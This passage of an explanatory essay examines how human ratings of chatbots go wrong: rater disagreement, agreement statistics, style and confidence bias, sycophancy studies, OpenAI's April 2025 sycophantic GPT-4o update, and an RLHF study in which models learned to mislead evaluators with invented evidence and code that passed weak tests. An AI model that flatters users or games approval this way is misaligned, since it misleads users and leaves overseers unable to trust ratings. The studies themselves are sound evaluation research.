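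Each group supplied roughly 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons, so the average model appeared in only 130 to 190 of them. Its share of wins is therefore uncertain by 7 to 9 percentage points either way, and a shift of one or two places is weak evidence that groups disagree. The larger effect of age is more convincing, because chance would disturb the ranks in all three kinds of group. Prolific sells access to panels like this one, so it has an interest in showing that such panels matter.

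*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Arena votes by prompt language. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly chosen language groups favoured opposite models 42% to 47% of the time. People writing in different languages may have asked for different things, which could explain some of the disagreement.

Ratings of particular qualities also differ between demographic groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports on 27,375 ratings collected from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. All the prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a small model without safety training. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants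 rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. People aged 51 to 60 rated them 41% less helpful than the youngest group did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than a difference in average score.

Not every study finds such gaps. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two actions in everyday scenarios, with ten raters for each scenario. All the demographic groups recorded were similarly likely to choose actions that showed a given trait. The groups could still have disagreed about particular scenarios, since opposite differences cancel in an average.

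Raters can also seem to agree because they have little to choose between. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers selected to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, their answers matched only 41% of participants' preferences. Sets of four answers generated in the usual way included a traditional one 15% of the time, compared with 60% when the researchers asked one model for four answers with diverse values. People who would have liked a traditional answer therefore rarely had the chance to vote for one.

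### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, but they would agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two housing advisers mark the same 100 letters "send" or "rewrite" and agree on 80. Each marks half the letters "send", so by chance they would both choose "send" for 25% and both choose "rewrite" for another 25%, giving an expected agreement of 50%. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, which means the advisers achieved 60% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

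The same 80% agreement can mean much less. If each adviser marks 90 of the 100 letters "send", chance alone would produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% agreement. Kappa is then −0.11, slightly worse than chance. The advisers agree on sending 80 letters but never on which ones need rewriting, which is what the evaluator most needs to know.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Fleiss' kappa for larger groups who all rate every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when raters see different items. All three measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

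Ali and colleagues calculated alpha for toxicity ratings within each group. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 for both men and women. Knowing a rater's gender or politics is therefore little help in predicting how that person will rate a given answer. A panel with the right number of people from each group can represent differences between groups, but it also needs enough people in each group to represent the differences within it.

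### Carelessness, unclear instructions and values

A low kappa shows that raters disagree but not why. They may be careless, understand the question differently, or want different things. The evaluator needs to find out which, because each cause requires a different response.

Evaluators can often spot careless raters because they work too fast or repeat one answer. Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time on many conversations, or who gave every conversation the same label. They removed 19 of the 123 raters in the US set. Evaluators can also include questions with obvious answers, though a respondent who uses a chatbot to answer may pass them.

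Careless votes are harder to detect on voting sites because a random vote looks just like a sincere vote between two similar answers. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that, in an experiment on 55,000 Arena votes, making 10% of the votes careless could move two of three models by five places. The paper suggests finding careless users by comparing their personal rankings with other people's. That risks removing people with unusual tastes, whose rankings also differ from other people's.

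A better test is to show raters the same pair twice. Careless raters will often contradict their earlier choice, while those with unusual but settled tastes will usually repeat it. But attentive people also change their minds. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again soon afterwards. Evaluators should therefore look for raters who are much less consistent than the rest, rather than expect perfect consistency.

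Unclear instructions make careful people disagree. Elangovan and colleagues borrow the example of asking whether a picture contains a dog. Raters may wonder whether a toy dog, a wolf, or a tail at the edge of the frame counts. To find such problems, an evaluator can have a few experts follow the instructions independently, then calculate kappa and ask the experts about the items they disagreed on. If agreement rises once the instructions explain how to handle the difficult cases, the wording was at least part of the problem.

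A very precise definition can help raters agree but miss what people mean by the word. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who defined violence on television so precisely that their raters agreed well, but the definitions put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. An evaluator could likewise define a "threatening" letter as one that mentions a court and get excellent agreement, even though no landlord uses the word that way.

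If attentive, consistent raters who understand the question still disagree, they probably have different values or tastes. Asking for their reasons helps confirm this. One tenant may prefer the apologetic letter because she wants to keep the peace, and another may reject it because he thinks tenants should stand up for themselves. The evaluator can also check whether people from the same background agree more with each other than with outsiders, and *GRASP* (2023) offers a framework for testing this. If they don't, the disagreement isn't necessarily an error, because people of the same age and politics can want different letters.

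### When a majority vote works

Majority voting works well when a question has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes. If each of five raters has an 80% chance of correctly reading the sum owed in a letter, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Voting is therefore a good way to correct careless errors, and it also works for unclear instructions as long as most raters understand the question as intended. If most misread it, the vote will reflect the misreading, so the evaluator should correct the wording first.

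When people disagree because their values differ, there is no right answer for the majority to find. If 60% of tenants want a firm letter and 40% want a gentle one, a larger panel will estimate those percentages more precisely, but the majority label will still be "firm". An evaluator who sees only that label can't tell this case from one in which every tenant wanted a firm letter.

This matters especially for safety, where a minority may notice a harm that doesn't affect the others. In Aroyo and colleagues' US dataset, raters called about a third of their conversations unsafe. The majority's label differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The expert may simply have been stricter. But a majority vote labels a conversation "safe" whether 45% of raters consider it unsafe or none do.

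Keeping the disagreement in the data may also help in training. Ali and colleagues report that models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on majority votes. However, a majority vote would turn their 5,475 toxicity ratings into at most 1,761 labels, so part of the benefit may come from more training data.

### Reporting a divided opinion

Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 votes on the letters, 900 from younger tenants and 100 from older ones, and knows that 70% of the city's tenants are younger.

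| What the evaluator reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of all votes | A wins with 56% (±3 points) |
| Separate results by group | A gets 60% of young tenants' votes (±3) and 20% of older tenants' (±8) |
| Full distribution | 560 votes for A and 440 for B, with the strength of each preference if the form asked for it |
| Weights matched to the city | A loses with 48% (±3) |

An average is easy to understand and uses every vote. It suits an organisation that has to choose one model, provided the voters resemble the model's users. But a choice that is good on average can leave a minority worse off. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels that each picked a favourite model for everyone in their US sample. Panels of 100 White participants seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels of 100, but their choices were worse for non-White participants.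 The best-liked model was people's top choice only 45% of the time, though chance alone would give 25% with four models to choose from.

Separate results would show an older tenant that people her age mostly prefer B. They require many more votes, though. Detecting a 60–40 preference takes about 263 votes in each group, according to the sample-size formula for pairwise votes. Dividing Americans into three age groups, four ethnic groups and three political groups makes 36 combinations, which together need about 9,500 votes for a single pair of models. An evaluator who tests 22 groups at the 5% level should also expect about one false difference.

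HUMAINE reduces this problem with a model that estimates how far each group differs from the overall result and moves estimates based on little data closer to that result. The model adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it would miss a preference found only among, say, young conservatives. Results by group can also encourage stereotypes that overlook people who differ from their group, such as the one in five older tenants in the example who prefer A.

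Reporting the full distribution of ratings avoids having to choose groups. It distinguishes a letter that everyone rates 4 out of 7 from one that half the raters give a 1 and the other half a 7, though both average 4. But it doesn't produce a ranking, and it includes careless answers along with sincere ones. It also needs many raters per letter, because five ratings can't show much about how a city's tenants are divided.

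Weights correct for a known imbalance in recruitment. In the example, each older tenant's vote counts as 3 votes and each younger tenant's as 0.78, so the groups contribute 30% and 70% of the total. Unequal weights reduce precision. By a standard approximation, the weighted result is about as precise as one from 690 equally weighted votes. Weighting also relies on the 100 older voters being typical of older tenants, which is doubtful if they all joined an online panel. Weighting could not have corrected the imbalance if no older tenants had voted.

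The deeper objection is that nobody has clear authority to set the weights. Petrova and colleagues match theirs to the US and UK censuses, but census data don't show whether the relevant population is all adults, the people who use chatbots or the tenants who need letters. Perhaps landlords should count too, since they have to read the letters. Kirk and colleagues also question whether every preference deserves weight, since people may want things that harm themselves or others. They recommend showing where individuals disagree before combining their judgments.

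This is a good reason to publish the weights and the data behind them, but not to prefer an unweighted average, because that also gives each group a weight, which depends on who happened to take part.

To avoid fixing the weights, Khalaf and colleagues propose looking for the mix of models that does as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. In the tenants' example, using A alone would win 20% of older tenants' votes against B, and using B alone would win 40% of younger tenants' votes against A. Using A for a quarter of requests and B for the rest guarantees at least 42.5% of the votes in both groups, whichever model it faces. On Arena's votes, the method selected a mix of four models, while pooling the votes had selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The worst-served groups did better with the mix, and the best-served did slightly worse. Someone still has to decide which groups to protect,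 and a group with few votes can determine the result by chance.

An evaluator comparing two models can instead publish the point at which the winner changes, for example that model A wins only if more than 75% of users are young. A housing charity can then check its clients' ages and choose for itself.

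## Do people reward correct answers or appealing ones?

People reward both, and a rating alone rarely shows which quality earned it, because correct answers are often appealing too. An AI-drafted letter to a landlord might win votes for its accurate sums, its tidy headings or its reassuring tone. To separate these effects, researchers have to make an answer more appealing without making it more correct. They have tried varying how an answer looks, how confident it sounds and how far it takes the user's side.

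### Length, formatting and citations

Most of the evidence on presentation comes from ordinary votes, where nobody controlled how the answers looked. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Their regression, the same kind as Arena's style control, included 13 style features. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, so it would win 52.6% of otherwise even contests. The odds were 8.3% higher for longer answers and 16.8% higher for answers with a more varied vocabulary.

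As in Arena's data, the features overlap, so the separate figures are hard to interpret. When tested alone, bold was associated with 27% higher odds of being preferred. Bold mattered less in conversations of several turns (3.1%) than after a single exchange (15.8%). People who read more may be less impressed by bold, but users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

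Correcting the Compar:IA ranking for style did not bring it closer to other measures of ability, although it should have if style were purely a bias. For 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure based on benchmarks, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. This fell to 0.70 after a correction for formatting and to 0.64 after the full correction. The formatting correction also slightly lowered the correlation with the six other benchmarks that Zilinskas and colleagues checked, although all seven differences could be due to chance. Yet the same correction moved one version of Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th.

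Rewriting the answers gives better evidence. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model exaggerate one feature of an answer, then rewrite the result to tone that feature down. They compared these two versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. The features were length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model clearly favoured it (0.36). People seem to have favoured lists, however, since the reward models strongly favoured them and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs.

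So padding alone may not win many votes, and long answers may often win in arenas because they contain more information. But the rewritten versions were blatantly padded, and subtler padding might do better. One rewrite changed "strengthens muscles" to "muscular fortification through resistance training".

A smaller test in *Judging the Judges* (2026) changed only the layout. People compared 30 pairs of answers with equivalent content, one in plain prose and one with headings and bullet points. The annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance, while four of the five LLM judges almost always picked the formatted version. The annotators probably didn't share a strong preference for formatting, but they could still have shared a moderate one. If each had independently picked the formatted version 62% of the time, they would also have agreed on 53%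 of pairs.

Citations can also make an answer more appealing without supporting what it says. In *Search Arena* (2025), where people compared chatbots that search the web, irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances of winning almost as much (a coefficient of 0.27) as citations that supported its claims (0.29). Many voters presumably noticed the links without opening them. Voters in *SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that supported the text, and answer length affected their votes less than half as much as in *Search Arena*. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also reports that people marked answers down when the citations didn't match the reference list, which they could check without leaving the page.

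### Answers that sound sure

The best-known experiment on confidence used models from 2023. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, began by asking which faults affect an overall rating. One group of crowdworkers checked answers for ten kinds of error:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claims to opinions or abilities that a chatbot doesn't have
- repetition
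- refusal of a reasonable request
- the wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual errors
- misrepresentation of something in the request
- self-contradiction

A different group rated the quality of the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresentations lowered them too, but much less.

The researchers then varied the tone by instructing the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in "a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". The raters saw only the answers. Because a change of tone might also change how many real errors an answer contains, the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves.

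| Instruction to the model | Answers that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers grew more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and their median pay was just over £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes on a pair.

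The researchers' own percentages are uncertain by around ten points either way, because the 300 answers were spread over five versions of the instructions, or about 60 answers each. The researchers also knew what they were looking for and could notice the tone as easily as anyone else. Still, the 22-point gap for assertive answers is too large for sampling error to explain. The effect of the cautious instruction is harder to interpret because it changed more than the tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. The table excludes refusals, but the remaining answers tended to be shorter and so had fewer facts to get wrong.

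Assertive answers also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. That could mean raters reward confidence, or that good answers come across as confident.

Later experiments isolate tone better, but they measure whether people believe or rely on an answer, not how they rate it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The explanations came in three lengths and expressed three degrees of certainty. Both length and certainty affected how much people believed the answer, and longer explanations made them more confident even when accuracy did not improve.

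In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) removed the content, showing bilingual participants a hard geography question and only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Participants then chose between relying on the model and looking up the answer. They relied heavily on confident openings in all five languages tested. This is risky because GPT-4o was wrong 15% of the time when it used its strongest expressions of certainty on exam-style questions. Rathi and colleagues add that people tend to rely even more on plain statements with no such wording. Deleting "definitely" from the tenant's letter therefore wouldn't help much, and the model would have to say that it is unsure of the notice period.

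Numerical statements of confidence have a similar effect. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people on how a model's answers affect their own. Seeing a model's answer raised their accuracy by 6 points and their confidence by 11. When the model also stated how confident it was, their accuracy rose by 7.5 points and their confidence by 16.

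### Answers that take the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is in 11 leading models. The models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The test set included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

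Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or sided with the voters, whose verdict the participants didn't know. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or neutral, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an affirming or a disapproving chatbot.

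| Effect of the affirming version, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
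| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality, even where independent readers had judged the advice wrong. Affirmation also left them 25–62% more convinced that they were in the right and 10–28% less willing to apologise, make the first move or change their behaviour. In messages to the other person, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not. Neither a warm tone nor knowing that the advice came from an AI changed these judgments.

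The evidence is strongest for the imagined disputes, because nobody had voted on who was right in the participants' own conflicts, and some of them may have been in the right. Cheng and colleagues also compared approval only with disapproval, so their participants may have been marking down criticism as much as rewarding flattery.

### Why a majority chose the sycophantic chatbot

In a follow-up, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the neutral chatbot that was missing from the earlier work. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, using three chatbots built from the same version of GPT-4o with identical instructions on tone and formatting. One supported the user's views, one questioned them, and the neutral one presented several perspectives. Models tend to agree by default, so a second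 step removed any remaining validation from the neutral chatbot's replies.

In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots about a situation of their own, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

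Another study fits this explanation. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot above the neutral one for emotional support and validation, but saw no clear difference in the information the two gave. A single question such as "Which chatbot do you prefer?" would mix judgments of support with judgments of information.

Using a neutral comparison also affects how harmful sycophancy appears. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people were no more likely to blame the other party after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot, and no less able to take that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other. But it is unclear how much of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from affirmation and how much came from the disapproving version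 making people reconsider.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found a weaker preference for flattery, with people picking the more flattering answer only about half the time, compared with 75–85% for LLM judges. But the human raters were judging replies to opinions the researchers had generated, so the flattery was aimed at someone else. John Schulman, who has worked on training models from preferences, suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer (in Lambert, 2025, *Sycophancy and the art of the model*). Users do both in arenas and when they click feedback buttons.

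### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

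OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. During training, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they weren't testing for sycophancy, and no evaluation before release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the model.

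The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, a signal also used to train the model. The other measures, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, could also reward flattery.

Lambert, an AI researcher, attributes the decision to a habit of trusting measurements over instinct. He argues that having so many measurements makes it easy to assume they cover everything. He rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose to keep people using it.

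OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and invite some users to try new versions early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

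The rollback removed the faulty version within days, but there is little evidence on how well the other changes worked. OpenAI published both statements within a week of starting the rollback, and neither includes a measurement of sycophancy before or after. Cheng and colleagues tested OpenAI's models but didn't compare versions from before and after these changes.

### Should a product simply give people what they prefer?

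A developer could reply that people use products for their own purposes. Someone who comes home upset after an argument may want sympathy, and a company that withholds it is deciding what is good for her. Ibrahim's participants had tried the alternatives before they chose, and feeling understood is a good reason to choose one. Lambert also wonders whether the withdrawn GPT-4o was the better assistant for most requests and bad only for personal reflection and debate.

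The reply is right about matters of taste. If the tenant finds bullet points easier to read, nobody else can correct her.

A preference is a weaker guide to what people want when it depends on a mistake. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the affirming model "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own view. People who wanted an impartial opinion and wrongly believed they had received one did not get what they wanted. Choices can also differ from stated wishes. In Ibrahim and colleagues' first study, people considered sympathy and validation much less important from an AI than from someone close to them, but wanted practical advice equally from both.

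A chatbot's answer can also affect people who don't get to rate it, such as a friend who never gets an apology or a landlord who receives an angry letter.

Even where the reply is right, it justifies only what the company sells. Knowing that users felt understood is little help to a reader who consults a ranking to find the model most likely to get the notice period right.

### Approval now and approval later

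The reply is more plausible if a product should serve the preferences people have after reflection. The tenant may like her letter on the evening she gets it because it is firm and reassuring. The next morning, she may compare it with a plainer draft and change her mind without learning anything new about the law or her landlord. Six weeks later, she knows whether the landlord accepted the payment plan and whether the deadline in the letter was correct. She could rate the letter differently each time, and most evaluations collect only the first rating.

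Using a sycophantic chatbot for longer doesn't seem to make people rate it less favorably. In Ibrahim and colleagues' longest study, 1,364 people were assigned to one of the three chatbots or to none, and those with a chatbot talked to it 12 times over three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot kept its lead in helpfulness ratings, and people felt increasingly understood by it. However, they gave these ratings straight after each conversation, so the study repeatedly measured immediate approval. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They had no particular reason to blame the chatbot for this, so it was unlikely to affect their ratings.

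Some evidence suggests that users' approval varies with the kind of harm a chat leads to. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, ran an automated classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for chats that might distort a person's beliefs, make moral judgments on their behalf or script their personal decisions. These chats received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the AI's words in a way that didn't reflect their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and regretting it. But it was still above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief.

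Part of that contrast comes from the definitions, since regret was one of the signs the classifier used. The data also can't show how the same users would have rated a different answer. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people can mark down advice that went wrong only if they find out it did, and someone who still believes a false story has no reason to rate it poorly.

### What evaluators can do

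The simplest remedy is to ask separately whether an answer is accurate and whether the rater likes it. The two ratings won't be fully independent if one person gives both. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither depends on the prompt. This influence can also be useful, since people who had first checked for errors gave overall ratings that reflected those errors more closely.

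It is therefore better to have different people answer the two questions. A housing adviser could check a bare list of the letter's claims, such as the sum owed and the notice period, against the records and the law without being swayed by the letter's tone. Tenants could then judge the letter as a whole. Having someone other than the prompt's author judge the answer should also reduce the reward for flattery, though an outsider may not know what the author needed.

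Style control can be applied to votes already collected, but it corrects only for features that someone has thought to count. Switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st on Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side, which at least shows readers when a model's position depends on the correction. An evaluator could add a term for agreement with the user, but this would also penalise a model for agreeing with a user who is right.

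Delayed ratings come closest to measuring what matters, but they are the hardest to collect. Even with a completion bonus, 15.7% of the people assigned to a chatbot in the three-week study didn't finish all their sessions. Ordinary unpaid users would drop out faster, and those who came back to rate the letter might mostly be people who had a very good or very bad result. The follow-up has to cover facts as well as feelings, because a tenant who never learns that the deadline was wrong will be as pleased after six weeks as she was on the first evening.

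Sycophancy tests don't depend on users noticing the sycophancy. The Reddit posts work as a test because independent readers had already given a verdict, but a model that condemned everybody would get a perfect score on them, so the test also needs cases where the user was in the right. Where there is no verdict, an evaluator can give the model the tenant's account of a dispute and, separately, the landlord's. A model that tells both of them they did nothing wrong is flattering at least one, unless nobody was at fault.

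Such a test could have given OpenAI's testers a number to weigh against the A/B results. Before seeing the test's results, the company would still have needed to agree on a threshold above which it would not release the model.

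## Can people judge work that they cannot check?

A rating measures quality only if the rater can tell good work from bad. This is fairly easy with the tenant's letter, because a housing adviser can look up the notice period in a few minutes. It would be much harder if the tenant had asked for a forty-page analysis of whether six years of service charges were lawful. An adviser could see in ten minutes that the analysis was tidy and cited plausible cases, but she might have to redo most of it to find out whether it was right.

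Errors that raters miss count in the model's favour. Suppose 60% of a model's analyses are correct, and advisers approve 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30%, or 66%. Suppose a new version is equally accurate, but its errors are harder to spot, so advisers approve 48% of the wrong analyses. Approval rises to 73%, which looks like progress, while the share of approved analyses that are wrong rises from 18% to 26%.

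### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval can have this effect. They used two tasks with known answers, so they could check the raters' judgments as well as the models' answers.

In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students of computing or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

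The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing each problem's two simplest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that evaluators approved | Judgments that were mistaken |
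|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments (reading) | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Arena votes (reading) | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Two simplest tests (programming) | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models became barely more accurate, so accuracy explains almost none of the increase in approval. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, so they would have done better by guessing at random.

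Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' work. Readers used their full three minutes before and after the training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and made arguments with fewer contradictions. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their tests, which the code often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

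Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the problem came from rewarding approval rather than from the training method.

The models were small and date from 2023, the time limits were short, and the programming reward made lazy testing easy to exploit. The effect may therefore be much larger or smaller in current models. But any model trained to win approval has the same incentive, because errors that evaluators miss do not lower its reward.

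Harder material can weaken raters' judgment even without such training. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. Like Hosking and colleagues' raters, they often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency.

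### When the person has the wrong answer

Raters can also be wrong about easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of questions that people should find simple but strong models sometimes get wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. To check that the questions were simple, they had four people answer each of 315 candidates without search engines, calculators or AI. The typical question took a minute and a half to answer.

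People got 80.3% of the 1,260 answers right. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to the person and four to the question or its answer key. On a question about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

These people were solving problems rather than rating a model, and a rater who can see a good explanation may do better. But if an evaluator uses one person's answers as the key, and 80% of those answers are right, a perfect model would score 80%, and a model that shared the person's mistakes could score higher. Taking a majority vote usually helps, but here it would have put the treaty answer in the key.

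The reviewer attributed only four of the 248 errors to faulty questions, which may be too few. After the researchers dropped the questions that people found hard, 251 families of related questions remained. An audit then removed 115 of these families for faults such as ambiguity or a wrong answer in the key. Many of those faults may have been in variants that the four people never saw, but finding so many makes the reviewer's count less convincing.

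People did worst on mathematics and reasoning (76–77%) and best on questions about images (84%), while the models did best on mathematics and worst on images. Human raters are therefore likely to notice when a model miscounts the mugs in an image, but they may be poor judges of its calculations.

Specialists face the same problem with harder work. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026), physicists supplied 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3.

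The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case. If the researchers had relied on the original solutions, they would have marked the model down on problems it had solved more accurately than the experts.

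Rechecking disagreements finds only some of the errors in an answer key. When a model and an expert make the same mistake, their answers match, so nobody has a reason to look again.

The better models' mistakes were also harder to see. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, two weaker models, applied formulas for five dimensions to a four-dimensional problem, which an expert would notice quickly. Chandra and colleagues call Claude Opus 5.5's errors subtle. In one case, the model took its initial data from a relevant published paper instead of using the data specified in the problem. A reader who knew the paper might well have recognized the numbers and trusted them.

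### What expert review adds and costs

Experts know what a piece of work is for and where it is likely to go wrong. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used this knowledge in *GDPval*, which tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI, which built the benchmark, recruited professionals to write tasks based on their own work and supply a finished example of each. The professionals needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. In one task, an audio technician has to draw a stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and monitor labelled. The average task took a professional seven hours.

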